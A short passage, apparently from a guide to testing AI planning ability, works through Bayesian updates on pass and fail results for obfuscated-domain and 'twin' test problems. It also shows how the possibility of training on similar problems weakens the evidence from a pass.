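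Failures are less informative here. A failure on the obfuscated domain lowers the estimated probability that the system can infer plans from 50% to 29%, and a failure on the twins lowers it from 50% to 24%. In this example, a system that can infer plans still fails 20% or 30% of the time, for reasons like those in the failure checklist.

The result for the twins depends mostly on the 0.05 figure. If the system may have trained on many similar twins, the tester might increase that figure to 0.40. A pass would then raise the tester's belief from 50% to only 64%, about as much as a pass on the obfuscated domain would.
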